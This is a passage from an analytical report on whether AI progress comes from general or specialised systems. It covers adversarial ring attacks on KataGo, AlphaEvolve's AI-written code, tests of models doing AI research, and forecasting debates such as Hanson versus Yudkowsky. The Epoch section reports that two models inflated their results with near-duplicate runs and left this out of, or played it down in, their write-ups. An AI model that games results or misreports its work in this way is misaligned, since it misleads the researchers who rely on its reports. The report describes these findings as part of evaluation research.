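KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. The new versions learned to beat the original adversary, but the adversary began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions, along with two others. One had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional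 network with a vision transformer. The table gives the win rates of attacks trained or retrained against each version.

| Version of the Go program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
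| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attacks had different amounts of training and the programs differed in strength. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, an attacker that began from an early version of the adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Every defended program still lost to some version of the ring attack. The variations between attacks looked minor to human players, yet the programs failed to apply what they had learned about one ring to the next.

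KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that doesn't extend to larger groups. This would be a shortcut in the strict sense, because the rule works for the groups KataGo usually meets but fails for unusual ones. The evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that a few channels in one layer responded very differently when they broke a ring by changing a single stone, but they did not work out what rule those channels follow. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn about positions that neither side would create.

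### The comparison with human skill

People develop fast responses too. Learner drivers have to think about each gear change, but after enough practice they can change gear while talking. Practised readers find it hard to see a word without reading it. These responses resemble amortisation, and they can misfire when the situation changes, as when a driver takes the usual road to work on a day off.

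The brain also has areas that respond especially strongly to faces or to written words. Damage to the face areas can leave a person able to recognise objects but not familiar faces. Experience shapes these abilities. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are much better with human faces. The area for written words must depend on learning, because people have been writing for only about 5,000 years, which is too short for evolution to have produced a region for reading.

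The comparison has limits. Evolution gave the brain much of its layout before any learning began, whereas a transformer's weights start out random. People also usually start with a slow method and speed it up through practice. AlphaZero is similar in that its network learns from its own search, but Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that Pythia's arithmetic rules had replaced an earlier, slower method.

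People can also correct a habit with very little evidence. A beginner at Go can learn to watch out for the ring attack from a short explanation, then recognise it in shapes and sizes they haven't been shown. KataGo trained on many such positions, but an attack using a slightly different ring could still beat it.

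## Can general systems build the specialised tools they need?

The arithmetic rules that language models learn in training work best on familiar numbers. A model that can run code can instead have a processor multiply long numbers exactly, which also takes far less computation.

### What it costs to multiply inside a network

Suppose a model with 70 billion weights has to multiply two 20-digit numbers. For each token it writes, it uses every weight for about one multiplication and one addition, which makes

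2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations per token

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes 20 × 20 = 400 products of single digits, plus the carrying. If the model writes this out in 1,000 tokens, it does about 1.4 × 10^14 operations. An ordinary 64-bit processor can split each number into two pieces and needs only four multiplications and some additions. Even if the processor takes 100 instructions for the whole job, the model does about a trillion times as many operations.

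The difference in time is smaller, because AI chips do many operations in parallel. A chip like the TPU 8i could generate at most 123 tokens a second for one user of such a model. At that speed, the written-out multiplication takes about eight seconds. A processor running three billion instructions a second does the same multiplication in about 30 billionths of a second, which is still about 250 million times faster.

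But the model also has to write the request to the processor. If it needs 50 tokens to copy the numbers, write the instruction and report the answer, it does 7 trillion operations, only 20 times fewer than before. The saving becomes enormous when the model writes a program once and the program runs many times. The cost per run is then

W/n + c

where W is the cost of writing the program, n is the number of runs and c is the cost of each run. For a million multiplications of numbers already stored in a file, a W of 7 trillion operations comes to about 7 million per multiplication. This is 20 million times less than having the model write each one out.

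AI researchers disagree about how general this penalty is. Some think an algorithm learned inside a network will run orders of magnitude slower than the same algorithm written directly for the hardware. Tree search, for example, has to query a model repeatedly, keep track of its position in an imaginary game and then go back to update the model. In theory an LSTM network could learn to imitate all this, but its built-in operations are poorly suited to it. Others think the slowdown need not be very large, because designers can choose a network whose operations suit the most efficient hardware, and training can then find good ways to use them. Those who expect a large slowdown reply that people would still have to invent the better learning algorithms.

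There is some evidence for each view. Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess transformer that replaced much of a search with a calculation well suited to a GPU. Language models, by contrast, are very poorly suited to long multiplication. The dispute matters less if the model can write the efficient program itself. One objection from those who expected a large slowdown was that an automated search over low-level code would solve the problem but wasn't feasible. Language models have since made such searches practical for programs that a computer can test.

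### Choosing a tool and writing one

Choosing an existing tool, writing a new one and inventing a better method are different abilities, and the evidence for each is different. Current models are fairly good at using existing software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with this ability can update a customer database or plot scientific data using specialised software that is not part of the model.

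Writing a new tool is harder. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind announced a system of that name which uses its general Gemini models to write and improve programs. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
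3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The system stores the good ones, keeping some variety so that it doesn't get stuck on a single approach.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model providing the mutations. The table shows what AlphaEvolve improved.

| What AlphaEvolve wrote | Compared with | Result | How developers checked it |
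|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule for data centres | Google's scheduling without it | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Over a year in use |
| Matrix kernel used to train Gemini | Previous kernel | 23% faster | Automated evaluation |
| FlashAttention kernel | Existing code, already optimised by a compiler | Up to 32.5% faster | Automated evaluation |
| Arithmetic circuit for a TPU | A highly optimised circuit | Fewer bits | Verification that it still gives the right results |
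| Method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | Strassen's method of 1969 | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Exact values, with no rounding error |

These are Google's own figures, and most of the gains are modest. The faster matrix kernel reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of training time and becomes s times as fast, the total time falls by

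f · (1 − 1/s)

If speeding up the kernel by a factor of 1.23 cut training time by 1%, the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. But 1% of the cost of training a leading model is a lot of money, and Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve reduced kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

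In the matrix result, a general system also beat a specialised one. DeepMind had built AlphaTensor specifically to find ways of multiplying matrices, but for 4×4 matrices it improved only on methods for binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve starts from an ordinary optimisation program and rewrites it. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* reports that the system improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes. Applied repeatedly to 4,096×4,096 matrices, the new 4×4 method would need about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, but it would not necessarily save time on a TPU, because a TPU's circuits follow the ordinary method.

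AlphaEvolve also wrote specialised tools for its own use. On many mathematical problems, it wrote programs to search for the answer instead of looking for it directly. Each program had a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, and started from the best answer that earlier programs had found. Early programs were good at making large improvements to a poor answer, and later ones were good at refining a nearly perfect one. Across more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

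People still had a lot to do. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of these mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Setup time probably depends on how easily people can write down what counts as a good answer. For some matrix sizes, researchers also got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

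### AI-written code for AI chips

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was regularly using the AlphaEvolve system to help design TPUs. The system also found better rules for what to remove from a cache, in two days instead of months. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used it to make neural force fields about four times as fast in both training and use. The announcement doesn't describe the code that was replaced, so some of this speedup may be because that code was poorly optimised.

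A better comparison with human experts involves triangle multiplication, the AlphaFold operation that developers have found hard to replace. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that in January 2026 TTT-Discover, a system that continues to train its model while working on a problem, wrote a GPU kernel for this operation that beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The kernel engineers who had set the task judged the result "legit". They said it used a strategy similar to that of the best human programmers but carried it out better, whereas most people had been less successful at combining the more complex operations. Expert inspection like this usefully supplements automated tests, which can miss errors on inputs that nobody tried.

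Other researchers have used AI to adapt these chips to new work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting them. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores each program, then returns only the correct, highly ranked ones to its database. Previously, programmers had to rewrite such programs by hand to use AI chips for other jobs.

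AlphaEvolve is limited because its language model writes each change in a single attempt and can't test it before submitting it. In March 2026, NVIDIA introduced AVO, which uses a full coding agent to write the changes. The University of Virginia's *Module: Coding Agents* explains that using an agent matters most for code that experts have already optimised heavily, where further progress requires running the program, finding out what slows it down and trying again.

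### Inventing a better training method

A faster kernel gives the same answer sooner, while a better method changes what the computer calculates. Human researchers invented one such method in 2024, a rule for updating a network's weights called Muon. It cut training time by 21% in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm is arguably an invention too, but AlphaEvolve had an unusually precise target (fewer than 49 multiplications) and an exact test of success.

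*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training procedure and asked each to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

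On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO gives, but it made training much slower and seems to have come from existing techniques that Sol had access to. Epoch reduced the figure to 15% after adjusting for training time and excluding gains that broke the task's intended limits. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better, although their transcripts show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Someone using such a system for research would therefore have to check its results carefully, which would take up some of the time it saves.

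The newer GPT-6 Astra got the best score, but it had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and based its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper too, but it gave up trying to implement SDPO after several poor results. Neither model matched the original. Their scores are weak evidence about whether models can invent methods, but they suggest that carrying out a known idea was still difficult. Epoch compared the models with only one human method, so the percentages could be quite different for another.

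### Choosing experiments

Research also involves deciding which experiment to run next, and models are much better at this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model or person being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code for every participant. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

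They measured efficiency by

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

where both reach the same score. If the expert's final score takes 40 hours and the model gets there in 20, for example, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, mostly because of the expert's pay.

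Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, which don't account for how much computation they used, have doubled only about every 15 months. Recent gains therefore come more from reaching good results with less computation than from reaching much better results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a language model classify 540 of the final submissions from 18 models. None contained an important component that wasn't already in the literature, but neither did the human submissions. Of the human submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a component. Experts with 40 GPU-hours and a clear score to improve apparently didn't need to invent anything, so the test can't show whether the models could have.

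A clear score makes the work easier. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks this could be chance, and the human experts had been given the scoring method, but real research often lacks a reliable measure of progress. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

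Tests of more open-ended work give less encouraging results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents spent six days on the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by language models with what researchers went on to publish. The models did about as well as human research communities on broad directions but far worse on concrete approaches. Comparison with later publications is an imperfect test, since a good idea may be one that nobody has pursued.

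There are some signs of change. In a contest to train a small image classifier the fastest, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening the training schedule. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable, by contrast, added new ideas to a stronger existing solution. Kinniment and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

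### When specialisation becomes cheap

General systems can change the economics of specialisation by writing good specialised code cheaply, even if they invent no new methods. In the earlier example of a tuned model, a $50,000 investment that saved 1.3 cents per use needed about 3.8 million uses to pay for itself. If an AI system could produce an equally useful tool for $500, the tool would need only about 38,000. Many jobs that are too small to justify a specialist's time could then have their own software.

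The same is true of moving software to specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that having to rewrite a program the size of Microsoft Office raises the number of chips needed for a twofold advantage to pay off from 81,000 to about 1.4 million. If AI did the rewriting for a hundredth of the price, the number would be about 95,000. Owners would also be less tied to a particular chip, because they could afford to rewrite the program for the next one. Cheap kernels could also help promising research methods that run badly on today's hardware, such as some of the equivariant networks.

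AI systems may use more specialised parts while the ability to produce those parts stays general. AlphaEvolve used the same basic procedure to produce scheduling rules, GPU code and circuits, and each result does one narrow job. Leela's scoring of positions for Stockfish is similar, except that Leela itself plays only chess. A growing number of specialised parts is therefore poor evidence that general methods are giving way, unless people still have to design those parts by hand.

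However, making a tool easier to build doesn't make it easier to check. AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator, and Google still had to verify that the new TPU circuit worked. Programs and circuits are relatively easy to test, so AI-made tools will probably spread fastest in those areas. But a program for choosing medical treatments could still need years of evidence from patients, even if it took an afternoon to write.

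## What does specialisation imply for generality and for forecasts of AI progress?

A system made almost entirely of narrow parts may still be general if it can build specialised tools when it needs them. The source of that generality partly determines how fast AI will progress and who will control it.

### Three models of general intelligence

The simplest possibility is that intelligence is a compact procedure that works across domains, much as long multiplication works for any two numbers. If so, a system that became better at predicting the weather would also become better at predicting elections. It would still have to learn the facts of each domain, because knowing chess openings doesn't help anyone play Go.

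General intelligence could instead be a fixed collection of narrow abilities, like a phone with separate apps for chess, translation and navigation. Improving the chess app doesn't improve the translation app, and the phone can't do a task it has no app for.

A general learner could produce narrow abilities as it needs them, a possibility people often overlook. This report calls such a system a specialist builder. It can improve through stronger individual specialists or through a better learner. Making AlphaZero's chess network stronger does not improve its shogi network, but a better training procedure could improve both once DeepMind retrained them. Progress in the learner therefore shows up mainly as faster learning in new domains, and less as better performance in domains it has already learned.

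Human brains are probably closest to a system that builds specialised parts as it learns. Practice shapes the brain areas that handle faces and written words, and in people born blind, the area that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading Braille. A fixed collection of specialised parts could not change in this way. But people also inherit some specialised structure.

Language models also mix general and narrow mechanisms. Llama's neurons for addition resemble a compact procedure because they work on plain numbers, months and hours, but many of the arithmetic rules in such models apply only to narrow cases.

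Knowing that the world is orderly is not enough to tell which design works best. Someone looking for high ground on one broad hill can keep walking uphill. A flat plain with a hundred separate towers is just as orderly, but finding one tower is little help in finding the others.

### Should AI specialise instead of aiming to be general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their goal. They say human intelligence is not general. Evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving around and recognising things, and people don't notice the kinds of tasks they are bad at. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player ever but is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer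 program.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, as well as learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Such a system is close to a specialist builder, and many people would call it general. They expect critics to say they are arguing about a word, and answer that a misleading word can lead a whole field to pursue the wrong goal, such as imitating people.

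The Carlsen example is weak because how well someone performs at one task doesn't show how many things they can learn. Carlsen loses to chess engines like Stockfish, but unlike them he can learn to drive, cook and speak a foreign language.

Their case for specialisation is stronger. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which on its own gives narrow learners no advantage over broad ones, but they also argue from limited resources. If a developer divides a budget B among n tasks, each gets B/n, which approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. That is true if work on one task never helps with another. If a share s of the work helps with every task, each task benefits from

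s·B + (1 − s)·B/n

which never falls below s·B. Suppose that half the work is shared and there are 100 tasks. Each task then benefits from 0.505·B, so a general developer needs about twice a specialist's budget to match it on all 100 tasks. With nothing shared, it would need 100 times as much. A company that sells to a hundred markets can easily spend twice as much as a company that sells to one, so the specialist's advantage at equal cost may not decide who has the best system.

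Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training a network on one task can also make it worse at another, because the tasks may compete for the network's capacity or pull its weights in different directions. They conclude that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either task. They allow an exception for a system that develops specialised parts internally, but this makes their claim hard to refute, since nearly any successful general model could be described as having such parts.

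Their most useful distinction is between domain knowledge and domain focus. They accept Sutton's bitter lesson and expect that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold. But they think such a system will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaZero's chess network, for example, needed very little domain knowledge but had a very narrow focus. A system's success without hand-built knowledge is therefore no evidence that it would have done as well with a broader job.

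Narrow models still lead in protein folding and chess, but in programming contests and olympiad mathematics, newer general models overtook specialised systems within about a year. The newer models had advantages besides breadth, so these cases show only that specialisation may not make up for being a generation behind.

### The reply from Hassabis and Musk

Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the main objection to Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, but the argument is Hassabis's alone. He made it before their paper came out, in reply to LeCun, who had said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis answered on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every environment that a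 computer could simulate. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that Musk wrote only "Demis is right".

Hassabis argues that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any calculation given enough time and memory. In principle, he says, a system with this architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also finds it remarkable that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess and build airliners.

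Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis had already conceded much of this, accepting in the same exchange that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning.

Both sides rely on an argument that proves less than it seems to. A home computer with enough memory can run any program, but it can't necessarily find the right one. We can therefore infer little about what a system will learn in practice from what it could compute in principle. The claim about a "tiny fraction" has the opposite problem. A yes-or-no question that depends on just ten yes-or-no facts has 2^1,024, or about 10^308, possible rules for answering it. Nearly all of these rules are random lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so a system could fail at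 almost every possible problem and still succeed at almost every useful one.

Hassabis's example of chess and airliners is better evidence, because it concerns useful tasks for which evolution could not have prepared anyone. Both this example and the adaptability that Goldfeder and colleagues want fit a specialist builder well. The two sides disagree more about whether to call such a system general, and whether one model or several should do the tasks, than about what the system could do.

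### Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* is an older dispute that deals more directly with forecasts. It began in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and its two main participants debated again in person in June 2011. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, argued that one AI system could improve itself within weeks or even hours until it far surpassed everything else, which he called "FOOM". He thought a few deep insights about the design of a mind would produce gains in every domain at once.

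Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected AI to improve as most technology does, through thousands of small advances by many companies that trade with each other. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he says intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. He compares AI to locomotives. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and even the largest jumps were a small part of the total improvement.

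The chance that human-level AI arrives surprisingly early depends heavily on how smooth progress is. Suppose it is 200 years away on average. If it depended on a single unpredictable discovery, the chance of getting it next year would be about 1 in 200, which Hanson considered high enough to justify preparing. If it depended on a very large number of small steps and researchers were only halfway there, the chance of finishing in the next five years would be close to zero. Hanson thought the second case was closer to the truth and that human-level AI was at least a century away.

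Both men later discussed AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go without human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took it as evidence for his side. Go players had built up their knowledge over centuries, and the program used none of it and played better after three days of training. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to hold that such accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design, without buying specialised parts from other developers.

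Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more of the simple general tools that computer science had produced, like superhuman ways to sort lists and to fit a line to data. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, so finding another one was little evidence that a few would be enough for everything. In the 2019 interview, he recalled that researchers in the 1960s had also expected a machine that mastered chess to be able to do anything.

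Both had a point about AlphaGo Zero. The program was good evidence about how much people need to teach a learner, because it showed that human knowledge can be unnecessary even in a game that takes people years to master. But the finished network could play only Go, so it was poor evidence about how broad a single learner can become.

### Who predicted better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched the debate for predictions that later events could test, and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. The table combines its main findings with more recent evidence.

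| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Whom the record favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they learn and how they improve? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does progress depend on large amounts of computation? | Yes | No, mainly on better algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Yes | Much less, with the right architecture | Hanson for language models, Yudkowsky for Go |
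| Will human-level work in one field require a broadly capable system? | No, specialised parts can do it | Yes | Mostly Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky once estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. Since then, progress in neural networks has depended on far larger machines.

Sharing between AI systems has also turned out to be easy. Researchers settled on a few architectures, as Hanson expected, so an improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text. Researchers can also combine two fine-tuned versions of the same image generator by averaging their weights. Yudkowsky had expected separately trained systems to store what they learned in forms that other systems couldn't use.

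The question about breadth is harder to score. Yudkowsky later said he had predicted in the debate that simple architectures would generalise widely, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no unambiguous statement of this. He did say that nobody could automate a job such as biology research without a system that could learn many other jobs too. The review was written when GPT-4 was one of the most capable models, and the evidence for breadth has grown since. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture had no special training in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each field needs its own long series of specialised advances. AlphaFold and Stockfish show that a system can be superhuman at one narrow task without breadth, but neither program does the whole job of a scientist or a chess coach.

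Hanson's forecast of a century or more now looks far too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

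Progress has been fast, but no single system has left all the others behind within weeks, as FOOM would require. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at the same time, which suggests that rival developers were close to each other even in one of the hardest areas of research. So far, AI has been broader and faster than Hanson expected, but has needed more computation, human knowledge and companies than Yudkowsky expected.

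### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, such as translation, design and planning, each with a bounded task. He proposes this as an alternative to both the sudden rise of one AI and a slow accumulation of narrow programs. Together, the services could eventually cover everything people want done, because one of them would develop new services. AI research would speed up as AI took over more of it, without any single system having to rewrite itself.

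Drexler thought a system with a bounded task could have broad knowledge. A translation system may need to know about medicine, law and football to translate well, even though its only task is translation. He also distinguished a system's competence from its ability to learn. Developers can collect experience from many copies of a system, train a new version centrally, and release it with fixed weights.

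In his proposal, the work of building specialist systems is spread across an industry. This differs from a fixed collection of services because one of the services creates others. AlphaEvolve already does a limited version of this work when it writes kernels and scheduling rules.

In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler says he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology turned out to translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He still thinks the services model describes AI well, because "Generality facilitates specialization": developers adapt general models to particular jobs with prompts and further training.

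But he concedes that language models weaken part of his argument. He had thought that combining many abilities in one agent would be more complicated than coordinating separate services, and language models provided an easier way to do it. He still saw no persuasive reason to prefer powerful unified agents, but expected people to build them anyway. The thousands of agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem only partly fit his model. They divided the work among themselves, but each could do many kinds of work, and people had not assigned each one a bounded service.

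### What the three models imply for forecasts

A simple formula makes the differences between the three models easier to see. The total effort needed to cover n domains is

F + n·c

where F is the effort to build whatever the domains share and c is the extra effort for each domain. For a compact procedure, c is close to zero. For a fixed collection, F is close to zero and c is large. A specialist builder needs both, but improving the builder reduces c.

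| Forecast | Compact procedure | Fixed collection | Specialist builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Fast in all domains after one advance | Slow, one domain at a time | Fast where the builder can learn quickly |
| Evenness across domains | High | Low, with unrelated gains | Low, with the largest gains where data and tests are cheap |
| Concentration among developers | High, unless rivals copy the procedure | Low | High for the general learner, lower for its uses |
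| Cost of entering a domain | Close to zero | High and roughly constant | Falls as the builder improves |

**Speed.** Suppose that covering 100 domains takes 6,000 units of effort under each of three approaches, where F is the effort shared across domains and c is the effort each domain adds. A compact procedure has only the shared effort, so one discovery that halves F saves 3,000 units. A fixed collection has no shared effort and a c of 60, so halving the effort in one domain saves only 30. A specialist builder has an F of 1,000 and a c of 50, so a better learner that halves c saves 2,500 units across all the domains, nearly as much as in the compact case.

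So the fact that intelligence has many parts does not imply slow progress. Work on different domains can also happen in parallel. If 100 copies of the builder each take one domain, they finish all 100 in the time one copy needs for a single domain, provided there is enough hardware and no domain has to wait for slow experiments.

The release of a stronger base model could help distinguish the three possibilities. If the model did better in nearly every domain at once, without adaptation, that would favour a compact procedure. If most of the gains appeared only after developers retrained it for each domain, but retraining was quicker than before, that would favour a specialist builder. If better base models repeatedly failed to help with specialised work, that would favour a fixed collection.

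A specialist builder can become more uneven across domains as it improves, even though every domain gets easier. The effort for a domain includes the AI's own work and the effort of getting data and tests from the outside world. Suppose the AI's work takes 50 units in any domain, while outside data and tests take 1 unit for programming and 500 for medicine. The totals are then 51 and 550, so medicine needs about 11 times as much effort as programming. If a better AI reduces its own work to 5 units, the totals fall to 6 and 505, and medicine needs about 84 times as much.

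Recent progress looks uneven in roughly this way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AIs are very good at software engineering work that is easy to check. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists a breakthrough in mathematics alongside AI's continuing difficulty running a business. A compact procedure could also produce this pattern if its developers had much better training data for mathematics than for business. If training only on mathematics and code made AI much better at running businesses, that would be stronger evidence for a compact procedure. It would be evidence against one if such training kept improving mathematics but did not improve business skills.

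How concentrated the AI industry becomes depends partly on how much a newcomer must spend to enter. With a fixed collection, a newcomer can enter one domain for 60 units, the same as anybody else, so many small developers can compete. With a compact procedure, it must spend 6,000 units before it can compete in any domain. With a specialist builder, it must spend 1,050 units to enter one domain if it builds its own learner, or 50 plus a fee if it rents one. This last case would produce a few large developers of general models and many smaller companies that adapt them, although the large developers could also enter the most profitable domains themselves.

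Whether rivals can copy an advance matters as much as cost. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson argues that a technology rarely arrives in one big jump, rarely improves abilities of every kind, and rarely stays secret within one project for long. All three would have to happen together for one developer to dominate. Language models have largely met the second condition, so the argument now depends more on the other two. Hanson's argument gains support if rivals keep matching each new ability within months, and it would be weakened if one developer kept a wide lead in many unrelated fields for several years while rivals could not reproduce its methods.

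*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions about political and economic events. Most of these systems come from startups that add forecasting scaffolds to general models, but general models alone are only about six months behind. This suggests that most of the ability comes from the general model. The startups may still keep their lead, since they can rebuild on each new general model.

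Systems for olympiad mathematics also became less specialised. Gemini produced its answers without the formal language that AlphaProof relied on, although it still had extra training on mathematical proofs.

Familiar subjects are a poor test of how much computation and expert help a general model needs to match a purpose-built system, because the model may have learned a great deal about them in training. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that LeCun defines intelligence by what a system does with a new problem it hasn't been trained on. To apply this to forecasts, researchers could invent a domain with its own rules and record how much computation and expert help each generation of models needs to match a purpose-built system there. A steady fall in both would fit a specialist builder, while no change between generations would support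 a fixed collection. A compact procedure would need little more than a description of the rules.
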